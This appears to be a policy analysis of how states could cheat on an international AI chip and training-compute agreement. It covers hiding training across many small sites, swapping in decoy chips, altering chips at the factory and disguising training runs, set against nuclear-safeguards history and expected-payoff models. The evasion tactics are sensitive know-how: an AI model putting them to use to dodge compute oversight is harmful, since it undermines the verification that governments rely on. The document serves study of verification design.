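| 10^24 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (as much as Llama 3.1-405B) | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

(The cheapest arrangement for the first row slightly overshoots its target.)

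Each of the round numbers matches a limit in an existing law or proposal. MIRI's draft agreement would ban training above 10^24 operations, the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models above 10^25, and California's SB 53 applies above 10^26. Rahman concludes that a developer could secretly exceed all of them.

Increasing a dispersed training run from 10^25 to 10^26 operations multiplies the hardware cost by more than 120 but raises the effective computation only about threefold. At 10^26 operations, about four-fifths of the computation is wasted, and the rest equals the estimated training computation of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Better algorithms would make a new model stronger than GPT-4 with the same computation, but Rahman's claim that dispersed training could produce models as capable as today's best still looks too strong for the most expensive case.

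These figures are also extrapolations. Rahman fitted the main loss factors to published experiments with models of up to 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies, then extended them to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. The largest real run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about 200 times fewer than the last row of the table. It matched an older model of similar size and lost less quality than the simulator had assumed, so Rahman changed that assumption in the evader's favour. More pessimistic values for another factor would halve the effective computation with about 2,000 sites. Rahman also assumes that the evader has enough fresh training data and that all sites finish each round at the same time, and acknowledges that both assumptions favour the evader. The lower rows are therefore uncertain, but the first is much less so because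 it is only about twice the size of a run that has already happened.

How much this matters depends on the agreement's threshold. The $1.6 million run needs only two sites and a few dozen chips, so only a very strict agreement would count it as a violation. Baker and colleagues' threshold is far higher, and a run in Rahman's simulator reaches it only with more than a hundred sites. But an agreement that tolerated much larger unregistered sites would also reduce the computation lost to dispersal, because a run could use fewer, larger sites.

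### What would expose a scattered cluster

A site with 16 H100e draws roughly 14 to 24 kilowatts, and satellites have no way to distinguish it from a shop with air conditioning. Detection would have to rely on chips, money, communications and people. Rahman judged how well several measures would work against private groups and against states:

| Measure | Against private groups | Against a state |
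|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Counting memory as well as speed when deciding which sites must register | Medium | Medium |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low |

These ratings are one researcher's judgement, and no measure scores "high" against a state.

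Tracking chips is more useful when they are scattered, because a cheater then needs more of them to make up for the losses. A hundred chips missing from a registry could support a small run. The largest case in the simulation needs about 75,000, and that many missing chips would show up in a registry unless most had never been recorded. But with methods that let different types of chip work together, a state could combine old, unrecorded chips with a few it had diverted more recently.

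The memory rule closes a loophole in MIRI's draft. The draft defined a registrable cluster by computing speed alone, so a site could stay below the limit while holding enough memory for a much larger model. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) announced that sites with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, would also have to register. A cheater would then need about five times as many sites. MIRI said in its April announcement that this would nearly double the cost, while Rahman's paper a month later put the increase at about 50% for a run of 10^25 operations. The extra sites matter more than the added cost because each one gives inspectors another chance to find the cheater.

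Financial investigators could look for unexplained purchases, much as banks look for customers who split a large deposit into small ones. Rahman expects them to notice a private company spending $441 million on unregistered hardware, but a $1.6 million purchase would not stand out. A state could also pay for the equipment from a secret military budget, and a foreign verifier would have no right to see the accounts unless the agreement granted one.

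Internet traffic is the least promising clue. The data would be encrypted, and each site would send less than an ordinary home connection can carry. Slowing everyone's connection enough to hinder training would harm the whole population, and an operator who has spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on each site can afford a better connection. Monitoring traffic might still help once a verifier had found one site, because that site's connections could lead to others.

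Inspectors would need a tip about where to look. The last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, which Rahman cites as a precedent, allowed 18 short-notice inspections a year, and 18 random visits in a country with millions of commercial buildings would almost certainly find nothing. Rahman recommends visiting the suspected sites at the same time, because a training run spread across several sites can continue after losing some of them.

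### Tips, interviews and spies

The first evidence of a hidden cluster would probably have to come from a person. Three of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues describe rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They treat satellite images and public information as supplements. An agreement could use the three human layers soonest, since none of them needs new technology, but it is unclear how well they would work. A whistleblower programme depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain, and interviews depend on how well the accomplices can lie. Better lie detection might help, but a government could abuse it. Intelligence agencies don't need the inspected state's permission, but other countries would find it hard to check their findings, and better security around AI models would make spying harder.

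The effect of numbers can be estimated in the same way as the effect of checking more chips. If N people know about the cluster and each has a yearly chance q of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so within five years is 1 − (1 − q)^(5N):

| People who know | One in 1,000 reports each year | One in 10,000 reports each year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 39% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 99% |

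Nobody knows the value of q for a secret state programme, and people don't decide independently whether to inform. An arrest could silence a whole workforce, while a change of government could bring forward dozens of informants at once. Still, the table shows that a tenfold fall in the number of people involved helps the cheater as much as a tenfold rise in their loyalty.

A cluster would need more repair technicians if its chips were spread over many small sites. Meta's training of Llama 3 was interrupted about once per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, 660,000 chips would suffer about 310 interruptions a day. If each took an hour to fix, about 40 technicians a day could handle them at a single site, although thousands of people would probably have helped to build it. Splitting the same chips into groups of 16 would produce about 41,000 sites. A technician who managed two visits a day would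 handle a quarter as many repairs, so the work would take about 155 people. If two people needed two days to set up each site, setting them all up would keep 660 people busy for a year.

Rahman and MIRI both argue that scattering a cluster creates many more potential informants, and these figures support that for installation and repairs. But the total may be closer to a thousand people than to tens of thousands. The largest run in Rahman's simulation, with about 4,700 sites, would need only around 75 people to install it in a year and 18 to repair it. Those numbers leave out drivers, landlords, guards and the officials who buy the chips. Many of these people might not know what they were helping with. An electrician who connected a cabinet in a warehouse, for example, could report only that.

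Rewards might encourage people to report a hidden cluster. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports, and the Senate has passed a bill that would create a similar programme for chip smuggling. Rahman still rates such programmes low against a state, because a foreign programme has trouble reaching people inside a secret project, and those people risk far more than their jobs. An agreement could require each government to let inspectors interview its AI staff in private. Even a vague tip could help, because knowing the county is sometimes enough to find a site, as it was with Amazon's sites in Mississippi.

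AI will change these numbers. The engineers who write a cluster's code and run its experiments are best able to explain what it is for, and AI systems are taking over their work first. A project that once needed 500 engineers might need 50, leaving the verifier fewer specialists to interview and fewer to notice missing from their old jobs. Technicians are harder to replace, because someone still has to fix faults such as a dusty fibre by hand. Unattended operation is possible, though. Teague and colleagues recount that Microsoft left a sealed capsule with 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney for two years, and fewer than 1% of them failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. Those servers had no AI chips, and Microsoft ended the project in 2024.

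Automation would also help verifiers. Epoch AI already uses AI tools to search permit databases, and improved versions of Clymer's program could re-examine every industrial building in a country each month. That would help most with sites above 10 MW, which are the ones satellites can already find.

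## How have states cheated on nuclear agreements?

Nobody has yet cheated on an AI chip agreement, but states have faced a similar choice under nuclear agreements for more than fifty years. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which nearly every country has joined, states without nuclear weapons promise never to make them and accept inspections by the IAEA. These inspections, called safeguards, track uranium and plutonium, because weapon-grade material is the hardest part of a bomb to obtain. A state can produce it by enriching uranium, usually in centrifuges, or by chemically separating plutonium from used reactor fuel, which is called reprocessing. Nuclear power uses the same processes, so a state that wants a bomb can divert material from its declared plants or build plants that inspectors don't know about.

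Most known cheating has involved secret plants. Baker (2023) found in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that no state had tried to divert a weapon's worth of material from a plant under comprehensive safeguards, the standard agreements that cover all of a state's nuclear material. Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while such agreements were in force, and the IAEA missed them.

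### Iraq hid its programme beside the inspected buildings

Iraq ran a secret weapons programme for about a decade while IAEA inspectors visited its main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha. Baute (2004), who headed the agency's Iraq office, writes in *Timeline Iraq* that most of the early secret work took place in undeclared buildings on that site. According to PNNL, an American national laboratory, Iraqi escorts took inspectors to only two or three facilities there, and earth banks 30 to 40 metres high hid the rest. Shortly before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA was still calling Iraq's respect for safeguards "exemplary" (Hymans, 2014).

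The programme came to light because Iraq lost the war, after which the UN Security Council ordered it to declare everything and gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. Iraq's April 1991 declaration listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and one uranium plant, according to *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, the Federation of American Scientists' compilation of IAEA reports. It left out the enrichment plants, the centrifuge sites and the centre for developing the weapon. Iraqi staff had buried the enrichment equipment, dug it up again and driven it from site to site. When guards held inspectors at the front gate of one military camp, the inspectors photographed a convoy trying to leave by the back, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots.

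Inspectors uncovered most of the programme that year through surprise visits, captured documents and cloth swipes that picked up uranium particles. But some of it stayed hidden until August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled the country. To pre-empt his disclosures, Iraq released more documents and described an attempt to recover highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel.

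That fuel was under safeguards. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq wanted a bomb quickly and its secret plants weren't ready, so it planned to use the declared fuel. The war stopped the work before Iraq extracted any uranium. This qualifies Baker's finding, since Iraq had at least begun preparing a diversion. A state that would build secret plants if it had years to do so can turn to declared material when it is in a hurry.

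### North Korea's plutonium didn't match its waste

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. On 4 May it declared a small amount of plutonium. It said all the plutonium came from damaged fuel rods, which it had reprocessed in a single run in 1990 at its Nyongbyon nuclear centre. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the liquid waste, and by July the results contradicted the declaration, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993).

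Inspectors can use plutonium samples to work out how and when the plutonium was produced. The mix of isotopes depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor. One isotope decays into americium at a known rate, so the amount of americium shows roughly when the plutonium was separated. The North Korean samples suggested that the state had separated plutonium several times and hadn't declared all of it. Hans Blix, then the agency's director general, told the Security Council that the declared plutonium and waste were "like two gloves which don't match", in a briefing published by the IAEA (1993). He couldn't say whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

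The inspectors then looked for the missing waste. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but Blix said that separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. An account on a United Nations website says the United States supplied satellite images of two undeclared structures of the type that usually holds nuclear waste. IAEA officials who visited one of them in September 1992 saw a single-storey building containing military equipment. Images taken during its construction showed a lower floor that landscaping had since hidden. At the other site, workers had covered the structure with earth, removed the road and planted trees.

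North Korea said both sites were military, refused to allow sampling, and accused the agency of inventing the discrepancies. In February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection, which can cover sites a state has not declared. In March North Korea announced it would leave the treaty, and on 1 April the agency's board found the country in breach of its safeguards agreement.

North Korea had separated plutonium before inspections began, so it broke the agreement by making a false opening declaration. Measurements contradicted the declaration about two months later, but this didn't stop the programme. North Korea later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

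States would be just as tempted to make a false opening declaration under a chip agreement. A verifier could expose one by comparing dies with memory stacks, much as inspectors in North Korea compared plutonium with waste. But the verifier would still need access to the places where the missing chips might be.

### Natanz and Fordow

Iran also built plants it hadn't declared. In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group revealed a large enrichment site at Natanz, where Iran was building underground halls for about 50,000 centrifuges. Iran later admitted it had been developing centrifuges since 1985, so the programme had run for about 17 years before it became public. The IAEA's board concluded in November 2003 that Iran had enriched uranium and separated plutonium in undeclared facilities.

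In September 2009 Iran told the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant. Days later the United States, Britain and France announced that they already knew about it. The plant, at Fordow, was inside a mountain near the city of Qom and had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, far too few to fuel a power station. Iran said it had decided to build there in 2007, so Fordow had been secret for at least two years.

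Part of the dispute was about when a state has to declare a plant. Under the original rules, Iran could wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In 2003 it agreed to declare new plants as soon as it decided to build them, but in 2007 it announced that it was going back to the old rule. The agency replied that Iran couldn't make that change on its own. Under a chip agreement, if a state only had to declare a data centre once chips were running in it, it could legally build a secret site and move the chips in later.

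Once exposed, both plants came under inspection, but Iran kept enriching uranium there. Baker notes that it reached levels close to weapons grade. Inspectors could see this but couldn't stop it. A state can therefore also approach a weapon openly and count on other governments to respond too late.

### What the IAEA changed

Before 1991, the IAEA judged each declared facility separately and rarely looked for anything else. The diplomats who designed the system in the early 1970s expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants, and many governments thought surprise inspections violated their sovereignty. In January 1992 Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, insisted that inspectors had missed Iraq's programme only because they lacked information, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Nuclear Inspection*.

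They also made little use of the powers they had. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, Kelley (2023), a former inspector who worked in South Africa, Iraq and Libya, identifies only two exceptions to the agency's practice of avoiding special inspections: Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993. Only North Korea resisted, because Romania's new government had itself reported the secret work of the regime it replaced. Kelley thinks the agency has in effect forfeited its right to special inspections, because demanding access from an unwilling government could cause a major crisis. The agency prefers "transparency visits", which both sides can describe as voluntary.

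In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model for a second agreement, the Additional Protocol. The agency's *Statement To The Fifty-second Session Of The United Nations General Assembly* said the protocol would give the inspection system "added teeth". States that accept it must declare much more, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuges, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and the other buildings on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice. They can also request access to any other location in the country to take environmental samples, although the state may offer an alternative if it can't provide access. Such visits are routine, so requesting one doesn't imply that the state has cheated.

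The protocol is voluntary, and its record is short. Baker found no known case of a state trying to build a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant while the protocol applied to it. Inspectors used it to take samples at three suspected sites in Iran, and found uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain. Iran had demolished most of the buildings at one of these sites in 2004, about 16 years before inspectors visited. In 2021 the agency was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states with both agreements in force, and couldn't yet say that those 60 had no undeclared nuclear activities.

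Even with the protocol, the IAEA depends on others to tell it where to look, and Baker considers tips from national intelligence agencies irreplaceable. Western intelligence agencies were following Libya's dealings with a Pakistani smuggling network before Libya gave up its programme in 2003. Israel bombed a building in Syria several years before the IAEA concluded that it was "very likely" an undeclared reactor. Of the programmes in Iraq, North Korea, Iran, Libya and Syria, North Korea's was the only one where serious suspicion began with the inspectors' own measurements.

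### Ranking the routes to a bomb

The IAEA used to treat similar facilities alike in every country, partly to avoid discriminating between states. It now increasingly designs a plan for each state as a whole, and it had completed 62 of these plans by the end of 2017. The plans are based on a method called acquisition path analysis.

Analysts collect what the agency knows about a state's reactors, plants, research, imports and uranium deposits. They then list every technically plausible way the state could get weapon-usable material. It could divert declared material, misuse a declared plant, import material secretly or build an undeclared plant, and most paths combine several of these steps. For each path, analysts estimate how long the state would need, given its skills and equipment. They set goals for detecting the steps on each path, giving priority to the paths the state could complete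 soonest. They then choose inspections and other measures to meet those goals.

Suppose a state could turn its declared enriched uranium into a weapon in one month but would need three years to build a secret enrichment plant. Inspectors would check the uranium about once a month, but might need to search for signs of a secret plant only once a year. If the state had no known reprocessing plant, they could spend less time on the plutonium in its used fuel. The IAEA has long applied this reasoning to declared material, checking it every one, three or twelve months depending on how quickly a state could use it in a weapon.

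The method can fail if the agency doesn't know what a state can do. A state with a secret reprocessing plant would look as if it needed years to extract plutonium, so inspectors would give that path a low priority. Russia and some other governments have objected that treating states differently invites political bias. The agency answers that it ranks paths by a state's technical ability, not its intentions. In a chip agreement, rival governments might accept such a ranking more easily than one based on suspicion, but they would still argue over the estimates.

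### Where chips differ from uranium

In some ways chips are easier to track than nuclear material. Nuclear plants that handle powders and liquids can't measure their contents exactly. A plant that reprocesses 800 tonnes of used fuel a year separates about eight tonnes of plutonium. A 1% measurement error would be 80 kilograms, ten times the eight kilograms that the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb. Chips come in whole units, so inspectors who find 999,990 in a hall that should hold a million know that ten are missing. Many countries also have uranium in the ground, and Iraq processed its own, but only a handful of factories can make advanced accelerators.

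Uranium and plutonium emit radiation, so an inspector can hold a radiation detector near a fuel assembly to see whether it is a dummy. AI chips don't, so the equivalent test requires the inspector to switch the chip on, and an altered chip can pass. Nuclear material can't contain a backdoor, so the safeguards record has no real precedent for an altered chip. The closest parallel is a state tampering with the inspectors' own cameras and seals, which the IAEA guards against with tamper-evident containers and calibration tests.

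Computing also leaves less evidence than nuclear work. Uranium particles can survive the demolition of a building, and reprocessing produces waste that is hard to hide. A training run leaves a model, some logs and waste heat, but the heat disperses, and a state could copy the model to a few drives and erase the logs within hours. Once the chips had left a building, inspectors might find heavy power cables and cooling pipes, but these could have served any data centre. An undeclared data centre might belong to a bank, whereas an undeclared centrifuge hall has almost no innocent explanation.

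The verifier would probably also have less time to find a hidden cluster than a nuclear weapons program. Iraq worked for about ten years without finishing a bomb. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at its peak. At 40% of that rate, 100,000 of them would match the estimated training computation of GPT-4 in about six days and reach 10^27 operations in about nine and a half months. A state that hid the cluster during construction would need to keep it secret for less than a year afterward.

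Baker is cautiously optimistic about applying the nuclear experience to AI. Baker argues that the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear verifiers managed, but only if governments first develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets and set up a limited inspection system that they can expand. Baker acknowledges that states currently give AI security a lower priority than nuclear security, so they may accept less intrusion. This optimism mostly concerns chips that inspectors can reach, and the nuclear record is much less encouraging about secret sites.

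### The cheating nobody caught

Historians can only count the violations that came to light. If inspectors are better at catching one kind of cheating than another, the known cases give a distorted picture of how states prefer to cheat.

This problem is smaller for declared nuclear plants than it appears. The IAEA aims for at least a 90% chance of detecting the diversion of a bomb's worth of the most sensitive material. If it achieves that, the chance of missing both of two independent diversions is at most 1%. But 90% is a target, and nobody has measured the true rate against a state trying to cheat. The lack of diversions could also mean that inspections deterred them, or that secret plants were easier. If inspections deterred diversion, a chip agreement would need equally thorough checks of declared chips to get the same result, and neglecting those checks because diversion is rare might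 lead to more of it.

Secret plants are harder to judge. Baker gives two reasons for thinking that few successful nuclear programmes remain unknown. States usually want others to know about their weapons, for deterrence and prestige, and new leaders often reveal what their predecessors did. Even so, South Africa kept its bombs secret for years. It built them in the 1980s, before joining the treaty, had secretly dismantled them by 1991, and disclosed them in 1993.

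The argument about deterrence doesn't apply well to AI. A secret bomb deters nobody, but a secret model could find software vulnerabilities, speed up weapons research or train its successor, and it would probably be more useful if rivals didn't know it existed. A state that ran a hidden cluster undetected would have little reason to announce it, so a lack of known violations would be weaker evidence of compliance under a chip agreement than under a nuclear one.

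### Why better monitoring may not bring agreement

Nuclear history also offers warnings about negotiating inspections. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, considers a possible agreement in which the United States and China would declare all large training runs and let each other monitor them. Daley argues that each improvement in verification can create a new obstacle.

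The information that proves a state is complying often also reveals other things about the state. Missile silos are fairly easy to check because they are large, fixed and distinct from civilian buildings. Biological weapons are much harder to check because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons. A large AI cluster is as visible as a silo, but the same chips inside it may serve commercial customers and the military. Inspectors who checked how the chips were connected and used could also learn where the state's bottlenecks were and how quickly it could mobilise its computing power.

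Better analysis adds to the problem. Even brief compliance reports might reveal a company's research schedule when combined with satellite images, job advertisements and power data, and a rival could store the reports to analyse years later with better tools. The inspected state would then want to share less, leaving the verifier less certain and more inclined to demand access.

Daley also argues that governments decide politically how much uncertainty to accept. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Opponents of a full ban pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, though it was uncertain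 whether anyone could do this in secret. Opponents of a chip agreement could make a similar argument about lookalike circuits, since nobody can rule out an alteration that imaging would miss.

To slow this cycle, Daley proposes "filterability", meaning that monitoring equipment should reveal only whether a state complied, and that state should be able to check what the verifier collected and kept. Daley concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined government. Rivals could also test verification methods together before negotiating, as a group of scientists did for two decades before the 1996 test-ban treaty.

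The nuclear record suggests that governments can escape the cycle. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. The Soviet Union rejected inspections in the early 1970s, then accepted them for intermediate-range missiles and later for long-range ones. But the IAEA's members agreed to strengthen safeguards only after a shock such as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme.

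Iraq also shows what can happen when uncertainty remains. In 1998 the IAEA warned that no countrywide search could fully prove that easily hidden items were absent. Inspectors left that December and stayed away for four years. Baute recalls that governments relied on the most pessimistic readings of unclear intelligence during that time, including defectors' stories that nobody could check. Inspectors returned in late 2002 and visited more than 140 sites. In March 2003 the agency reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, but asked for more time to finish. The United States and its allies invaded later that month, and their own search found nothing to contradict the inspectors.

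## Which route would a state that meant to cheat choose?

States that cheated on nuclear agreements mostly built secret plants, but they were responding to the inspections of their day, and a state under a chip agreement would face different odds of being caught. No published study appears to compare substitution directly with a hidden cluster, so ranking the two has to start from what each would cost and what would expose it.

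### The weakest check

To hide a violation, a state has to get past only one of the four subgoals, as Baker and colleagues point out. A state that cares most about secrecy will pick the one where the verifier is least likely to catch it, so the verifier's overall chance of catching that state is roughly its chance on that subgoal. Suppose checks on declared chips catch 90% of attempts and the search for hidden clusters catches 30%. A state that knows this will build a hidden cluster and face a 30% risk of being caught, even if the chip checks improve to 99%.

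Baker and colleagues treat this as an approximation. A state might accept a riskier route if the safest one cost far more. It might also commit small violations at several points, and their combined risk could be higher or lower than that of one large violation.

Whether a state gains by splitting up its cheating depends on the kind of check. Under random sampling, no number of decoys is small enough to be safe. If inspectors check 29 chips in a fleet where 10% are decoys, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the state spreads the same decoys over two fleets of that size and inspectors check 29 chips in each, their chance of finding at least one across both fleets is still 95%.

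Checks with a margin of error do leave room for some undetected cheating. If power meters at a site with a million chips can't detect differences below 5%, the state can hide the work of 50,000 H100e there. It could split another 50,000 among five buildings of about 9 megawatts each, slightly too small for Clymer's program to recognise as data centres in satellite images. The state would still have to find chips and trustworthy staff for those buildings.

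The weakest-link principle also assumes that the state knows which check is weakest. If the verifier catches 20%, 50% and 80% of attempts on three routes, a state that knows these figures can choose the route with a 20% risk, but one that has to guess faces a 50% risk on average. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping some verification methods confidential and publishing others, so that outsiders can test them and both sides can trust them. But a state is unlikely to welcome equipment in its data centres if it isn't allowed to know how that equipment works.

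### When cheating pays

Let G be what the state gains if it succeeds, L the penalty if the verifier catches it, C the cost of the scheme, and p the chance of detection. The state pays C in any case. It gains G with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p, so its expected gain is (1 − p)G − pL − C. This is positive when:

**p < (G − C) ÷ (G + L)**

If the scheme costs almost nothing and the penalty equals the gain, a state can expect to gain from cheating whenever the chance of detection is below 50%. If the penalty is nine times the gain, the chance of detection must be below 10%.

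G is the hardest term to estimate. A government that signed the agreement because it feared losing control of powerful AI should value a secret project less, since the project would carry the same danger. But it might still want a slightly stronger system than its rivals have.

L is the penalty the state expects, which may be smaller than the one in the treaty. Baker and colleagues list sanctions, export controls, the withdrawal of security guarantees, cyberattacks and military strikes among the possible responses. Most of these also hurt whoever imposes them, so a cheating state may bet that its rivals will hesitate.

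The penalty could also depend on the route. A warm building or an unexplained shortfall in computing work would only start an inquiry, and for such cases Baker and colleagues propose steps ranging from requests for clarification to focused investigations, temporary shutdowns and partial penalties. A fake accelerator with a registered serial number is much harder to explain innocently.

A government could also blame a private company. To limit this excuse, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report violations on their territory, so a government that should have noticed a violation but said nothing would look complicit. The excuse would be fairly believable for smuggled chips in a rented warehouse, but not for 100,000 fake chips in halls that the government had opened to inspectors.

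If two routes offer the same gain G and carry the same penalty L, the state should choose the one with the lower value of C + p(G + L), where C is the route's cost and p is the chance of detection. A route that costs S less is therefore worth choosing only if it raises the chance of detection by less than S ÷ (G + L). As G and L grow, cost matters less, and the state's choice comes closer to the weakest-link principle of taking the route least likely to be detected.

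### The same 100,000 chips by each route

Suppose a state has declared a million accelerators, each equal to one H100, and wants 100,000 H100e for undeclared work. Assume success is worth $100 billion to it and exposure would cost it $50 billion. Both dollar figures are invented to set the scale.

At $30,000 each, the 2023 price that Baker and colleagues use, the chips are worth $3 billion. A state that uses chips it already owns avoids buying them but loses the declared work they would have done, so the $3 billion is a cost of every route. A hidden site would need about 88 megawatts at the ratio of Meta's Eagle Mountain data centre. Under Epoch AI's cost model, the land, buildings and power equipment would cost about $1.1 billion, and the example assumes that secrecy raises this to $2 billion.

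The remaining costs are also assumptions: $2,000 for each decoy, $500 million to build under-reporting into a new chip design, and $100 million to falsify records of work on genuine chips. The chances of detection are assumed too. The search for the site, including satellite images, informants and intelligence, has a 50% chance of success, as do rack inspections for decoys. Investigators have a 10% chance of tracing chips that the state bought before the agreement.

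| Route to 100,000 H100e | Cost | Assumed chance of detection | Cheating pays below | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden cluster, using chips bought before the agreement | $5.0 billion | 55% | 63.3% | $12.5 billion |
| Hidden cluster, using chips freed by decoys | $5.2 billion | 75% | 63.2% | −$17.7 billion |
| Chips altered at the factory, no separate meters | $3.5 billion | 20% | 64.3% | $66.5 billion |
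| Chips altered at the factory, separate meters | $3.5 billion | 80% | 64.3% | −$23.5 billion |
| Forbidden work on genuine declared chips | $3.1 billion | 60% | 64.6% | $6.9 billion |

The break-even chances of detection all fall between 63% and 65%, so the differences in cost barely affect the result. A $2 billion saving would justify only 1.3 percentage points of extra risk of detection. If the gain and the penalty were both a tenth as large, the same saving would justify 13 points, and a hidden cluster would be worth building only if the chance of detection was below 33%.

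The order of the rows therefore depends on the assumed chances of detection, which are guesses. Separate meters alone move the altered chips from the best option to the worst. The gain needed to justify cheating is a more useful result. At these odds, a hidden cluster using chips bought early pays off if success is worth more than about $72 billion, while a cluster supplied by decoys pays off only above $171 billion.

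The 60% figure for forbidden work on genuine chips is especially uncertain, because the state has to explain a tenth of its computing and could do so in many ways, such as describing training as another kind of work. According to Ansari, software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using signs such as power use and network traffic. But those tests were in cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tried the software against disguised work.

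The state could also divide one training run into many small jobs. Ansari cites a calculation that the training of the language model BLOOM, about 5.8 × 10^23 operations, could be presented as 58 separate jobs of 10^22. Some false claims about what the chips were doing would be implausible. Baker and colleagues note that an AI company would look suspicious if it claimed to have used $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. They suggest that a state could run its non-AI work on ordinary processors, which would leave it fewer false explanations for how it used its accelerators.

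### Decoys must pass two checks

A state that uses decoys has to get the fake chips in its declared racks past inspectors and also hide the site where the genuine chips went. If the rack inspection and the search for the hidden site each have an independent 50% chance of catching the scheme, the verifier catches it 75% of the time.

A hidden cluster supplied in another way also faces two checks, because investigators may trace the chips as well as find the site. Since investigators could find the site in either scheme, the safer choice depends on whether they are more likely to find a fake in a rack or trace an undeclared chip. Under the assumptions above, they have a 50% chance of finding a fake and a 10% chance of tracing a chip. Decoys are safer only if tracing is more likely than finding a fake, so they appeal mainly to a state that can't get undeclared chips by other means.

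The 75% chance of catching the scheme assumes that the two checks are independent, and they may not be. The same security service would probably protect the racks and the secret site, so a state that is good at hiding one may be good at hiding the other. Baker and colleagues warn that a state could limit a violation to a small group of vetted people kept under surveillance. If the two outcomes had a correlation of 0.5, the verifier would catch the scheme 62.5% of the time, and in the example the decoys would be just about worthwhile.

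But getting around one check often creates evidence that another can detect. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that puts a data centre underwater to avoid satellites and then has to hire one of the few companies able to build it, whose employees might reveal it. Decoys have a similar weakness. Once inspectors find one, they know the serial number of a genuine chip that must be somewhere else and have a reason to look for the rest.

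The dummy servers in the Super Micro case are the nearest real example of chip substitution. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports that, according to the indictment, the defendants staged them for both the manufacturer's compliance staff and the Commerce Department. Repeating an inspection adds little if the same kind of replica can pass it every time.

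The brokers had allegedly already sent the real servers to China, and they needed the dummies because an inspection was coming. The dummies hid a diversion through the supply chain, whereas a state under an agreement would use them to make the diversion possible. The brokers also had an easier job, since their dummies sat in a warehouse and didn't have to compute anything.

### What would reverse the ranking

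In the example, substitution looks worse than a hidden cluster mainly because old chips are hard to trace. If a tight chain of custody let investigators catch 70% of attempts to smuggle in or hold back chips, a cluster supplied that way would face an 85% chance of detection. Substituting decoys, still at 75%, would then be safer for the state. Better tracing would therefore raise the lowest risk at which the state could supply a hidden cluster from 55% to 75%, not 85%, because the state would switch to decoys.

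This reversal could happen gradually, as chips bought before the agreement wore out and the state needed replacements. By then every new accelerator might be under inspection from the factory onwards, and swapping decoys for inspected chips might be the easiest way left to get real ones.

Decoys would also cost less if the agreement put some of the declared chips into sealed storage, because the $3 billion charge for lost work would disappear.

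If verification relies heavily on the chips' own reports, a cheating state has more reason to alter chips at the factory. In the example, this is by far the best option when there are no separate meters. Only a state with influence over chip design or production could alter chips this way. Ansari notes that fewer than two dozen factories could make chips with features below 14 nanometres in 2023, and warns that this concentration may not last. If production spreads, more states will be able to do so, and tracking the supply from outside will become harder.

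Even if inspectors had no test that could detect the factory's alteration, the engineers who made it would know. If there were 200 of them, and each had a one in 1,000 chance of reporting it in any year, the verifier would have a 63% chance of hearing about it within five years, close to the break-even point. If each engineer's yearly chance were one in 10,000, the verifier's chance would be below 10%. Because the alteration comes so early, these engineers may have to keep the secret longer than the builders of a hidden cluster would.

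Both routes also need people to train the model. Baker and colleagues counted the people credited in the technical papers on three leading models: 287 for GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. A secret project could probably manage with fewer. But if there were a 30% chance that one of its AI staff exposed it, the probability of detection would rise from 55% to about 69% for the cluster with early-bought chips and from 75% to about 83% for the one with decoys. The cluster with early-bought chips would still be harder to detect, but neither would be worthwhile.

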